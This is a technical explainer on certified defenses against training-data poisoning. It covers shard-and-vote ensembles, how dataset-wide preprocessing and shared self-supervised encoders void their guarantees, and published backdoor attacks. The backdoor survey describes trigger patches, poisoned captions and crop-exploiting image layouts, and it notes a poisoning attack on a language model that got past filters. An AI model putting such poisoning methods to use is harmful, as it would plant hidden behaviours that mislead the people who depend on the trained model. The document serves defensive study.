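# Shared preprocessing and nondeterministic training in partition-aggregation defenses against data poisoning

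## How voting over separate shards certifies a prediction

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves. Partition-aggregation defenses split the training set into separate shards, train one sub-model on each shard, and have the sub-models vote on the prediction. Inserting or removing an example changes only one shard, so if the winning class leads by enough votes, a stated number of such changes could not have altered the outcome.

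The proof of that conclusion assumes that each sub-model depends only on its own shard of the dataset. Real training pipelines often violate this assumption. They may compute normalization constants or a vocabulary from all the data before splitting it, or train with randomness that makes two runs on identical data produce different models. In such cases the proof no longer applies, but this does not show that an attack would work.

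### Attacks, defenses and certificates

Poisoning attacks range from flipped labels that lower a model's overall accuracy to backdoors that cause misbehavior only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small visual pattern or a phrase. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defenses by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some limit the influence of bad examples during training, and others inspect or repair the model afterwards.

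Most of these defenses are empirical, meaning that they are supported by the failure of known attacks against them. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) describe the literature as a cat-and-mouse game in which new attacks soon break each new defense. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for example, word-frequency filters, language-model judges and paraphrasing the data all failed to stop a poisoning attack on Google's Gemma-3 model.

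A certificate holds against every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. Here, each certificate covers the model's prediction for one test input, and its certified radius is a number of inserted or removed training examples that provably cannot change that prediction. Earlier guarantees concerned average accuracy and assumed that the test data and the clean training data came from the same distribution, an assumption that certificates for single predictions do not need.

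The unit of the attacker's budget depends on the threat model. In general poisoning, the attacker inserts or removes whole training examples, so altering an example counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion. A label-flip attack changes only training labels, so the natural unit is one flip.

### The voting scheme

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the first certified defense of this kind against general poisoning. The method has four steps.

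1. Apply a fixed hash function to each training example and take the remainder after division by k. The remainder determines which of the k shards receives the example.
2. Train one sub-model on each shard, separately from the others.
3. Give a test input to all k sub-models and count the votes for each class.
4. Output the class with the most votes. If classes tie, output the one with the smaller class index.

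For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. Many other functions would also work, as long as the result depends only on the example being hashed. An attacker then cannot move an honest example into a different shard by poisoning other examples, reordering the data or changing the size of the dataset.

Write V(c) for the number of votes that class c receives. If c wins, the vote gap is

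G = V(c) − max over rivals c′ of [V(c′) + t(c′)],

where t(c′) is 1 if the rival has a smaller index than c, and 0 otherwise. The term t is the tie-breaking correction: a rival with a smaller index needs only a tie to win. The certified radius is ⌊G/2⌋, half the vote gap rounded down.

Suppose k = 250, and for some photograph 150 sub-models vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and the other 40 are spread over the remaining classes. "Cat" has a smaller index than "dog", so no correction applies, G is 90 and the radius is 45. An attacker who changes 45 cat votes to dog votes produces a 105–105 tie, which cat wins. Changing one more vote makes dog the winner, 106 to 104. If "dog" had the smaller index, G would be 89 and the radius 44. A radius of 45 covers 22 altered examples, since each alteration counts as two changes.

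### The proof

Let D be the dataset the defender trained on, and let D′ be any dataset that differs from D by at most r insertions and removals. Let V′(c) be the number of votes for class c after training on D′.

The hash sends each example to one shard, whatever else the dataset contains. So r insertions and removals can change at most r shards. The next step carries the whole argument:

> **If a shard is unchanged, its sub-model is unchanged.**

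At most r sub-models therefore differ between the two training runs, and at most r votes differ. The winner c can lose at most r votes, so V′(c) ≥ V(c) − r. Any rival c′ can gain at most r, so V′(c′) ≤ V(c′) + r. Class c still wins if V′(c) ≥ V′(c′) + t(c′) for every rival. In the worst case this requires

V(c) − r ≥ V(c′) + r + t(c′), or equally 2r ≤ V(c) − V(c′) − t(c′).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over all rivals is G. The prediction therefore does not change if r ≤ G/2, which is equivalent to r ≤ ⌊G/2⌋ because r is a whole number.

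The emphasized line is the only step in the proof that depends on the training procedure, and everything after it is arithmetic on votes. The line follows from Levine and Feizi's definition of a sub-model as a deterministic function of its shard. This definition assumes that the shard is the function's only source of training data and that the function returns the same model every time it receives the same shard. Levine and Feizi met the second condition by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

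*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) stresses that the defender does not need a clean dataset to begin with, because the radius is computed from the votes on whatever data arrived. If an attacker had already added 45 examples to the dataset used for the cat photograph, the clean dataset would lie within the radius, and training on it would also have given "cat". An ensemble whose models mostly agree on a wrong answer can have a large radius too, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies at a given number of changes. This figure is pessimistic in one respect, since it lets the attacker make a different set of changes, up to the full number, for each test input.

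### Why one poisoned example counts as one lost vote

The proof assumes that any change to a shard could make its sub-model vote for any class. In the worst case, the vote moves from the winner to the strongest rival, which reduces the gap between them by two votes. Real networks seldom react this strongly. With 50,000 training images and 250 shards, each sub-model learns from about 200 images, and one poisoned image often won't change its vote.

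To account for that, the defender would have to bound the effect of one example on a trained neural network, which is hard. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier exact method that handles only a few hundred training points, and a less computationally demanding one whose bounds become useless within a few training iterations. DPA avoids the problem by treating each sub-model as a black box. The certificate then holds for any architecture and learning algorithm, as long as the emphasized line is true, but its radius may be far too small.

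How much the black-box count underestimates robustness depends on the threat. For label-flip attacks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues computed the fewest flips that would change each sub-model's vote to each class, then the smallest combination of flips that would change the ensemble's answer. They worked mainly with idealized, infinitely wide networks, for which the first calculation is exact. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, their method with 10 shards certified up to 26.5% more flips in the median than the black-box count did with 1,000 shards. This result does not apply to attacks that insert images.

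For general poisoning, the evidence that certificates understate robustness comes from attacks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, planted a backdoor by adding a black square to some training images from a reduced-resolution ImageNet and relabeling them. With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70.27% of the time against a single model and 22.51% of the time against a vote of 16 sub-models, although 16 votes can certify a prediction against at most 8 changes. But with 128 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 83.50% of the time against the same ensemble.

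### Two refinements of the vote

Finite Aggregation deliberately uses each example to train several sub-models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into kd small parts and copies each part to d of kd sub-models, so that each sub-model still trains on about 1/k of the data. A poisoned example can affect d of the kd votes, the same proportion as in DPA, but the defender knows which d votes. Those already cast for the rival class cannot help the attacker further, and changing a vote for a third class closes the gap by one instead of two. The certificate adds up the damage from the r worst parts. With d = 1, the method is the same as DPA. On CIFAR-10, the certified share of test images rose by up to 3.87 percentage points, but training took d times as much computation.

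Run-Off Election uses the same sub-models but counts their votes differently. DPA does not use the 40 sub-models that voted for neither cat nor dog. Rezaei and colleagues add a second round in which every sub-model votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. If 25 of the 40 preferred cat, the tally would become 175 to 75, and the radius against a simple switch from cat to dog would rise from 45 to 50. The attacker could also make two classes overtake cat in the first round, or make a third class displace dog and then beat cat in the run-off. The certificate is therefore the minimum over both rounds. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, training for Run-Off Election took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

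### Certified results from 2020 to 2026

Levine and Feizi's first results against general poisoning differed sharply between MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The median radius below is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to one half.

| Dataset | Shards (k) | Median certified radius | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
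| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% |

No radius can exceed k/2, so a large radius requires many shards, which leaves each sub-model with little data. This hardly matters on MNIST, where a sub-model trained on 20 digits is right about half the time, but 3,000 of them voting together are right 93% of the time. Sub-models need more examples to classify photographs. At k = 250, the average CIFAR-10 sub-model was right on only 35.17% of test images, so the cat photograph with its 150 votes is an unusually easy case. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is harder still. Wang and Feizi measured an accuracy of 52.53% for a single model, 35.92% with 3 shards and 18.29% with 16.

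This trade-off may be close to unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, then no defense on a training set of N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. The paper proves this for several simplified problems. DPA can tolerate a number of the same order of magnitude, because N examples fill N/n shards of size n. If the conjecture holds, the way to a larger radius is to use sub-models that need fewer examples, and better data augmentation alone doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10. For the same reason, it is tempting to give sub-models help from outside their shards.

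By 2023, the best variant from Rezaei and colleagues, which averages 32 models per shard before the run-off, certified 61.51% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 changes and 47.61% against 20, using 50 shards. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call partition and vote the current state of the art against general poisoning, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, call it the most effective approach for images. The main alternative is training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit each example's influence on the model. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the certificates from such training, uses DPA as a benchmark, and extends DPA's guarantee to attackers who alter the test image as well as the training data.

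Gosch and colleagues found that the plain method fails on graph data, where labels are scarce. On Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset, splitting the data into 281 shards left each with an average of 4 labels for 7 classes. Even with 80 shards, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model. To fix this, they generate extra labels and edges inside each shard from that shard's data.

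The method has worked better with language models. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the output to a different valid tool call, close to the maximum possible of 250. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model before fine-tuning, but on one graphics processor a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples, not the data used to train the pretrained model that all 500 sub-models start from.

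## What a step computed on the whole dataset does to the proof

Levine and Feizi write the vote of sub-model i as f(P_i, x), where P_i is its shard, x is the test input, and f stands for training a model and running it on x. The dataset enters this expression only through P_i. In many real pipelines it also enters by another route. The pipeline computes something from all the training data, such as an average, a vocabulary or a feature extractor, and passes the result to every sub-model. If D is the whole training set and A(D) is that result, the vote becomes

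f(A(D), P_i, x).

Suppose an attacker inserts one image, which the hash sends to shard 7, and call the new dataset D′. Shard 8 contains the same examples as before, but sub-model 8's vote was f(A(D), P₈, x) and is now f(A(D′), P₈, x). By the emphasized line of the proof, the two votes should agree because P₈ is unchanged, but nothing guarantees this once A(D) changes to A(D′). The same problem affects every other untouched shard. With k = 250, one insertion changes one shard, but the proof does not rule out a change in all 250 votes. The arithmetic that follows is still correct, but it relies on the unjustified premise that one insertion changes at most one vote.

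### Per-example steps and shared steps

In a per-example step, each example's result depends only on that example. A shared step produces a result that depends on the whole dataset, and several sub-models use that result.

Shrinking each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels is a per-example step. If shard 8 holds the same photographs in D and D′, the shrunken photographs are also the same, and so is sub-model 8. The resizing can therefore be treated as part of f.

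Subtracting the dataset mean is a shared step. If 50,000 images have a mean brightness of 120.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), adding one white image raises the mean by about 0.0027. The pipeline then subtracts a slightly different number from every pixel in all 250 shards, which changes every sub-model's training data. If the pipeline subtracts the mean from the test photograph at prediction time, all 250 votes depend on the whole dataset, even if training never used the mean.

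The proof still holds if this step instead subtracts 128 from every pixel, because each image is then processed independently of the others. It also holds if the step subtracts each shard's own mean from that shard's images, because a new image changes only the mean of the shard that receives it.

The proof needs the following isolation condition:

> Let D and D′ be any two datasets that the attack could turn into one another. For every i, if P_i = P_i′, then f(A(D), P_i, x) = f(A(D′), P_i′, x) for every test input x.

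The simplest way to meet this condition is to ensure that A gives the same output on every dataset the attacker could produce. Whether it does depends on what the attacker can alter. Gosch and colleagues build this into their version of the theorem by dividing the data into a part known to be clean and a set of objects that may be poisoned. Every sub-model can use all of the clean part. The hash that assigns an object to a shard can depend on the clean part and the object itself, but not on any other object that may be poisoned.

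The label-flip certificate for graphs treats the edges and node features as clean and splits only the labels into shards, so every sub-model trains on the full graph and the certificate still holds. Levine and Feizi had earlier done the same for images. In their label-flip defense, the vote is f(samples(D), P_i, x), where samples(D) is the set of all training images without their labels. Flipping labels does not change samples(D), so the isolation condition holds. Inserting an image does change it, so the same pipeline has no certificate against general poisoning.

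A shared step is a leak, then, only if the attack in question can change its output.

### Sensitivity and the corrected radius

Some leaks affect only a few sub-models, and part of the guarantee still holds. The sensitivity s of a pipeline is the largest number of sub-models, over all datasets, that can change when one example is inserted or removed. With separate shards and no leak, s = 1.

To find the radius for a general s, let D′ differ from D by r insertions and removals, and make these changes one at a time:

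D = D₀, D₁, D₂, …, D_r = D′.

Each dataset in this chain differs from the one before it by a single example, so at most s sub-models change at each step. A sub-model that differs between D and D′ must have changed at one step or more. At most rs sub-models therefore differ in total, and the vote count from the original proof goes through with rs in place of r. Class c still wins if 2rs ≤ G, so the corrected radius is

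**⌊G/(2s)⌋.**

Gosch and colleagues prove an equivalent result. They multiply the number of changes by the largest number of partitions that one poisoned object can affect, and require the product to be at most ⌊G/2⌋. When a step is computed on the whole dataset, the count must be of affected sub-models rather than partitions, because the shared step can alter a sub-model whose partition is unchanged.

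For the cat photograph, where k = 250 and G = 90, the cost depends on how widely the sub-models share a mean:

| Images over which the pipeline takes the mean | Sensitivity (s) | Corrected radius |
|---|---|---|
| Each shard separately | 1 | 45 |
| Groups of five shards | 5 | 9 |
| The whole dataset | 250 | 0 |

In the middle row, a new image changes the mean of one group, so all five sub-models in that group train on altered data. The radius falls in proportion to s and reaches zero well before s = 250. The photograph's radius is 1 at s = 45 and 0 at s = 46.

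If s = k, the radius is zero for every input, even when the vote is unanimous. The winner can't have more than k votes, so G ≤ k, and G/(2k) is at most one half, which rounds down to zero. By the same calculation, the radius is zero for any s above k/2, where one example could alter a majority of the votes. Like a single model trained on all the data, such an ensemble has no certificate. Gosch and colleagues note that in an earlier graph defense every node belongs to all the partitions, so the defense's certificate against altered node features works for classifying whole graphs but not individual nodes.

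### Why the bound must hold for every dataset

A defender might try to measure s by inserting or removing one example, retraining, and counting how many sub-models changed. Even testing every possible single change would give only the sensitivity at that one dataset, which can be much lower than s.

Suppose the pipeline rounds the mean brightness to a whole number before subtracting it. With 50,000 images and a mean of 120.4, it subtracts 120. Inserting or removing one image moves the mean by at most about 0.003, so the pipeline still subtracts 120 and only one sub-model is affected. The measured sensitivity is therefore 1, which suggests a radius of 45 for the cat photograph. But inserting 38 white images raises the mean above 120.5, so the pipeline subtracts 121 and all 250 sub-models train on different data. The 38th step in the proof's chain of datasets therefore changes 250 sub-models,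 although each of the first 37 steps changes only one.

Rounding partly repairs the proof. No set of 37 or fewer changes can move this dataset's rounded mean, so within that limit the pipeline behaves as if the mean were fixed, and a radius of 37 is justified. In general, if the defender can prove that A(D) stays the same under any q changes to the dataset, the radius is the smaller of q and ⌊G/2⌋. Testing single changes is not enough to prove that A(D) stays the same under q changes.

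Another reason to take the worst case over all datasets is that the defender's dataset may already be poisoned. The chain then runs from that dataset to a clean one that the defender has never seen and cannot test. The same difficulty arises in differential privacy, and *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) likewise defines the sensitivity of a preprocessing step as a worst case over all pairs of neighboring datasets.

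### Overlap that the defender counts

The proof still holds when an example reaches several sub-models, provided that the defender accounts for how many it reaches. Finite Aggregation sends each example to d of its kd sub-models by design, so s = d. If cat wins the same share of the vote as before, the gap grows from 90 to 90d, because there are d times as many sub-models. The corrected radius is ⌊90d/(2d)⌋ = 45, the same as with separate shards.

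Finite Aggregation's advantage comes from its finer count, which uses the actual votes of the d sub-models that each example reaches. In a small case that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate this, six sub-models trained on separate shards cast three votes for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can change a cat vote to a dog vote, producing a 2–2 tie.

Now let d = 2, with twelve sub-models that vote in the same proportions: six for cat and two for each of the others. Each example reaches two neighboring sub-models, and we suppose that no two neighbors both vote for cat. One poisoned example can then remove at most one cat vote while adding two dog votes, so cat still wins, 5 to 4.

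The formula ⌊G/(2s)⌋ doesn't account for this, because it counts every affected vote as one that originally went to the winner. If dog has the smaller class index, G is 3 and the formula gives a radius of 0, but the finer count certifies one change. Counting the overlap also works with other voting rules. Rezaei and colleagues apply their run-off election to both separate and overlapping shards.

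In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure overlap by time period. Their defense trains one sub-model each period, say a month, on the data from the last n months, and the latest k sub-models vote. Data from one month reaches n sub-models, and an attack that lasts τ months reaches at most τ + n − 1 of them, however many examples the attacker inserts.

A finer count of the sub-models each example can affect does not help when preprocessing uses a mean taken over the whole dataset. Every example can then affect every sub-model, and in the worst case all of them switch their votes to the rival class.

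### A void proof and a working attack

Three claims about a leak in a defense are easily confused but need different evidence: that the certificate has no proof, that a small change to the data could alter the prediction, and that an attacker could alter the prediction in a way they choose.

A reader can show that the proof is void without training any models, by finding a shared step in the pipeline whose output the attack can change. Subtracting the dataset mean is such a step, so if the pipeline includes it, the radius of 45 for the cat photograph is unproved.

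The claim may still be true. Overturning that prediction by switching votes from cat to dog would require switching 46 of the 150 cat votes. Whether a change of 0.0027 in brightness could do that depends on how neural networks train, and can't be determined from the vote count. Showing that the prediction can change requires finding a second dataset within the stated radius and showing that training on it gives a different prediction.

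One of the two claims can probably hold without the other, because the black-box count can be too pessimistic, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed for label flips. Their radius for infinitely wide networks is exact, so an attacker who can make one more flip than the radius can change the prediction. Their exact method does not cover ordinary networks or inserted images.

An attacker who can change a prediction may still be unable to choose the result. Suppose a pipeline seeds every sub-model's random number generator with the total number of training examples. Removing any example changes every sub-model's seed, so s = k and every certified radius is zero. If the vote on a photograph was 101 to 99, the new seeds could easily change the winner, but an attacker who cannot train the ensemble cannot predict which class will win. An attacker with the data and enough computing power could simulate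 training at many dataset sizes, find one that gives the desired answer, and add enough examples to reach it.

To show that an attacker can steer a shared step, researchers have to specify what the attacker knows and build the attack. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) describes an attack on the unlabeled data used to train an encoder, a network that turns inputs into feature vectors. If all k sub-models use the same encoder, such an attack has one target instead of many.

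If researchers look for an attack through the dataset mean and find none, that does not restore the certificate. The ensemble may be a good empirical defense, but its radius of 45 is still unproven.

### Constants fixed before the attack

A certified radius compares the training run that took place with the one that would have taken place if the attacker had changed up to r examples, or had left them alone. A number in the pipeline can undermine this comparison only if it would differ between the two runs, so the test is whether it would have been the same without the attacker.

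The proof still holds if the defender fixed the subtracted number before the attacker could act. Suppose a pipeline subtracts 120.4 because an engineer averaged a similar collection of photographs two years ago. Those photographs may closely resemble today's training set or even form part of it, but no later insertion or removal can alter the number, so A(D) = A(D′) and the constant is not a leak. This is true even if the attacker knows the number, because the certificate already covers attackers who know the entire pipeline. A poorly chosen constant may lower the accuracy of the sub-models, but it does not invalidate the proof.

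In Wang and Feizi's temporal model, the clean training set is the one that "would be collected if there were no attacker". Each example has a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection, and the attacker can't insert or remove examples with birth dates before the attack began. This assumption is reasonable for the dated HuffPost headlines on which they test their defense, because an attacker might get a poisoned headline published but couldn't backdate it. If an attack began in March, it could change a mean that the defender recomputed in April but not one computed in February.

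The defender has to store the mean computed in February. In the ordinary threat model, an attacker may remove any training example, whatever its date. If the defender recomputed the mean in April from the examples dated February or earlier, the result could therefore differ, and the mean would again be a shared step that the attacker can influence.

The code alone may not show whether a constant was computed from the current dataset. The line "subtract 120.4" looks the same whether the number is two years old or an engineer computed it last week from that dataset. In the second case, the number is the output of a shared step that is missing from the code, and the defender can learn this only by asking when the number was computed and from what data.

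The starting date of the attack is also an assumption. If the attacker was already active in January, the February mean might have been different without them, and the radius does not cover that difference. Wang and Feizi's measure of earliness, the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, can express this limit. If collection ended in June and the constant came from data up to February, the constant is safe against attacks with an earliness of up to four months. If the attack started earlier, the defender would have to treat the constant as a leak.

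## Features learned from all the training data, and pretrained models

With 250 shards, each CIFAR-10 sub-model has about 200 photographs from which to learn to detect edges, textures and shapes, and to learn which combinations of them make a cat or a truck. Only the second task needs labels, so a defender can train one encoder on all 50,000 photographs without their labels and have each sub-model learn the classes from its own shard. This makes every vote depend on the whole dataset, but it can make the sub-models much more accurate. When Levine and Feizi did this, sub-models averaged 86.25% accuracy, against 35.17% for sub-models that learned everything from their shards.

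### Learning features without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the data itself. RotNet, which Levine and Feizi used for handwritten digits, rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to predict the rotation. The network needs some representation of a 7's strokes to tell whether it is upright or inverted. After training, the defender discards the final layers, which predict the rotation, and keeps the rest as an encoder.

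For photographs they used SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. SimCLR makes two random variants, or views, of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colors. It trains the encoder to produce similar feature vectors for two views of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors for views of different photographs. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, give a general loss function for such methods. For one photograph it is

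−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ) ) ].

Here z and z′ are the vectors for the two views, and the zⱼ are the vectors for views of the other photographs in the same training batch. The function sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls as z moves toward z′ and away from every zⱼ.

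This formula uses no labels, but it does include other photographs. Each photograph affects the features of the others in its batch, and all of them influence the same network weights.

### SS-DPA and its proof

Levine and Feizi call their semi-supervised variant SS-DPA. It works as follows.

1. Set the labels aside and sort all the training images by their pixel values.
2. Train one encoder on all the images.
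3. Assign the images to k shards according to their positions in the sorted list.
4. For each shard, train a classifier on the encoder's feature vectors for that shard's images, using only that shard's labels. With SimCLR, this classifier is linear: it scores each class by a weighted sum of the features.
5. Take a vote, as in DPA.

Many semi-supervised methods mix labeled and unlabeled data throughout training. Training 250 sub-models this way would require processing the full dataset 250 times. Levine and Feizi chose methods that finish training on the unlabeled images before using any labels, so they could train the encoder once and reuse it. Each of the 250 classifiers then took 0.43 minutes to train on one GPU.

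The proof covers label-flip attacks. Let D′ differ from D in at most r labels.

- The unlabeled images are the same in D and D′, so deterministic training produces the same encoder from both.
- The sorted order is also the same, so every image stays in its shard.
- One flip therefore changes one label in one shard. Every other sub-model has the same images, labels and encoder as before, so it casts the same vote.

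At most r votes change, so the arithmetic in the DPA proof gives a certified radius of ⌊G/2⌋ flips. The theorem assumes that no image occurs twice in the training set, and an attacker who changes only labels cannot break that assumption.

Inserting, altering or removing one photograph, by contrast, can change the encoder and therefore the feature vectors in every shard, so the sensitivity is k and the corrected radius is zero. A poisoned photograph can have this effect even if its label is correct, because the encoder never uses labels.

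Sharing each encoder among fewer sub-models would not recover much of the radius. If groups of five shards each trained their own encoder on 1,000 photographs, one insertion could affect five sub-models, and even a unanimous vote of all 250 sub-models would have a radius of only 25. A plain ensemble of 50 larger shards, each with its own encoder, has the same maximum radius.

### Why 124 label flips do not compare with 5 insertions

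Levine and Feizi's two methods gave the results below on CIFAR-10 with 250 shards. The zero in the last row follows from the sensitivity of k.

| | DPA | SS-DPA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 55.65% | 90.33% |
| Median certified radius, label flips | 5 | 124 |
| Median certified radius, insertions or removals | 5 | 0 |

Levine and Feizi report that DPA has a radius of 5 for insertions and removals. This radius also holds for 5 label flips, because the hash uses only pixel values, so flipping a label leaves the image in its shard. SS-DPA's radius of 124 is close to the limit of 125 for 250 votes, but it covers only label flips and gives no guarantee against attackers who add images.

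The shared encoder causes both the larger radius and the missing protection. It makes the sub-models accurate, so they agree, which produces the large vote gap. With 1,000 shards of 50 photographs, the average SS-DPA sub-model was still right 75.83% of the time, and the median radius rose to 392 flips. Some of the improvement over DPA may come from the architecture, since DPA's sub-models for CIFAR-10 used a different one from SimCLR's.

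The benefit also depends on how hard the images are to classify. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, SS-DPA had a median radius of 485 flips, compared with 448 changes for DPA, but slightly lower accuracy. On a dataset of German traffic signs with 100 shards, the shared encoder raised accuracy from 55.90% to 96.76%, and the median radius was 50 flips, the maximum possible with 100 votes.

### Exact certificates with the same encoders

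EnsembleCert, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method for label flips, starts from Levine and Feizi's pretrained encoders. Its median radius on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips with 10 shards and 173 flips with 1,000 shards.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model with no partitions. Some CIFAR-10 predictions remained certified at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The black-box count can certify a vote of 1,000 sub-models against at most 500 flips. In several of their comparisons, the single model had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model, so partitioning may not help against label flips once good features are available.

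The calculation treats the feature vectors as fixed and varies only the labels, so these certificates depend entirely on the encoder, as SS-DPA does.

### How one encoder can turn many votes

Levine and Feizi's experiment on the digits 1 and 7 is a simple example of the danger. They grouped all 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, and gave each of 13,007 sub-models a single labeled image. Each sub-model voted for its image's label if the test image fell in the same cluster as that image, and for the other digit otherwise. The ensemble was right on 95.5% of test images and certified each correct prediction against 5,952 label flips. That radius corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551.

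Suppose an attacker alters one training image, slightly moving the center of one cluster. A test image almost equally far from the two centers may then switch clusters. If the training images stay in their own clusters, nearly every sub-model reverses its vote on that test image, and the result becomes about 551 to 12,456. The attack then changes the prediction itself, rather than only exposing a gap in the proof. Most test images lie farther from the boundary and would not switch clusters because of a single altered training image.

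A SimCLR encoder can fail in a similar way. Suppose a poisoned encoder gives any photograph with a small colored patch nearly the same feature vector as a truck. A sub-model that learned to recognize trucks from a clean shard will then classify a patched cat as a truck. If each sub-model recognizes truck features 86% of the time, about 215 of 250 will vote for "truck". Adding more shards does not help, because every sub-model uses the same encoder.

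*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) measured the similarity between the feature vectors of pairs of images after adding a trigger patch to both. In an encoder with 0.01% poisoned training data, the typical similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. The encoder's output for these patched images depended mostly on the trigger rather than on the rest of the image.

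### What attacks on encoders achieve

Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP-style models, which train an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images from the internet. To make the model misclassify a particular photograph, they added copies of it captioned as the wrong class. Three poisoned examples among 3 million gave a 40% success rate when the model classified images by comparing them with written class descriptions. To plant a backdoor, they put a checkerboard patch on various images and captioned the images as the target class. About 300 such images, or 0.01% of the data, gave a 50% success rate.

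This is limited evidence about SS-DPA for two reasons. Captions let the attacker state the desired class, whereas SimCLR trains only on images. Carlini and Terzis also found that the backdoor could work with written class descriptions but fail with a linear classifier trained on the same encoder's features. SS-DPA uses this kind of linear classifier.

Later attacks need no captions. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) exploits the random cropping in contrastive learning. Each poisoned image places a picture from the target class beside an unrelated picture with a trigger in the middle. When one random crop captures the target picture and the other captures the trigger, training pulls their feature vectors together because both crops come from the same image. Chen and colleagues derived the layout that makes such pairs of crops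 most likely, in which the two pictures touch and fill the whole image.

They added about 650 of these images, or 0.5% of the data, to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features. The classifier assigned 64.8% of triggered test images to the attacker's class when the encoder was trained with SimCLR and 97.1% with SimSiam, a related method, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. In a separate test, turning off random cropping during encoder training reduced the attack's success rate to 0.9%, but accuracy fell from 66.1% to 36.1%.

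Dai and colleagues tested six attacks under the same conditions, with SimCLR and three related training methods. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the images and chose "truck", one of the ten classes, as the target, so an attack with no effect would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10, range over four training methods | Success on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | about 10% | not tested |
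| CorruptEncoder | about 10% | not tested |
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | near chance |
| CTRL | about 10–98% | near chance |
| BLTO | 91–93% | about 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% to nearly 100% | about 85% to nearly 100% |

Dai and colleagues say that PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed because both assume that the target class is absent from the encoder's training data. In SS-DPA, the encoder and the classifiers use the same images, so the target class is present and both attacks would probably fail there too.

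The high success rates for BLTO overstate the effect of its poisoning. Chen and colleagues found that its triggers fool the model 80–90% of the time even when the encoder's training data contain no poison. After they adjusted for this, BLTO's success against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7% to 15.6%. The adjusted figure is the relevant one here because, as Wang and Feizi explain, a partition certificate covers backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data. If a trigger fools a cleanly trained ensemble, the certificate shows only that a limited amount of poison would not change the wrong answer.

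Small training choices also affect how often an attack succeeds. The CTRL attack, which hides its trigger in slight color variations, succeeded 97.9% of the time against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 in Dai and colleagues' test but 22.0% in Chen and colleagues'. When Chen and colleagues stopped blurring images during training, their figure rose to 81.1%. A defender therefore cannot infer the risk to a particular encoder from a published success rate.

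The most recent attack, from *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), targets models that group images without labels. It puts small patches on 5–20% of the training images. The patches usually survive cropping and recoloring, so the model learns them as a stable feature, and a second part of the loss then gathers patched images into the same clusters. Adding the patches to test images lowered a cleanly trained model's accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet only from 89.5% to 89.0%. The damage after poisoned training was substantial but varied between datasets.

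### From a poisoned encoder to a poisoned vote

These results make an attack on SS-DPA through its encoder plausible, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons a shared encoder and counts the votes of a partition ensemble built on it. The closest experiments test a single classifier built on a poisoned encoder.

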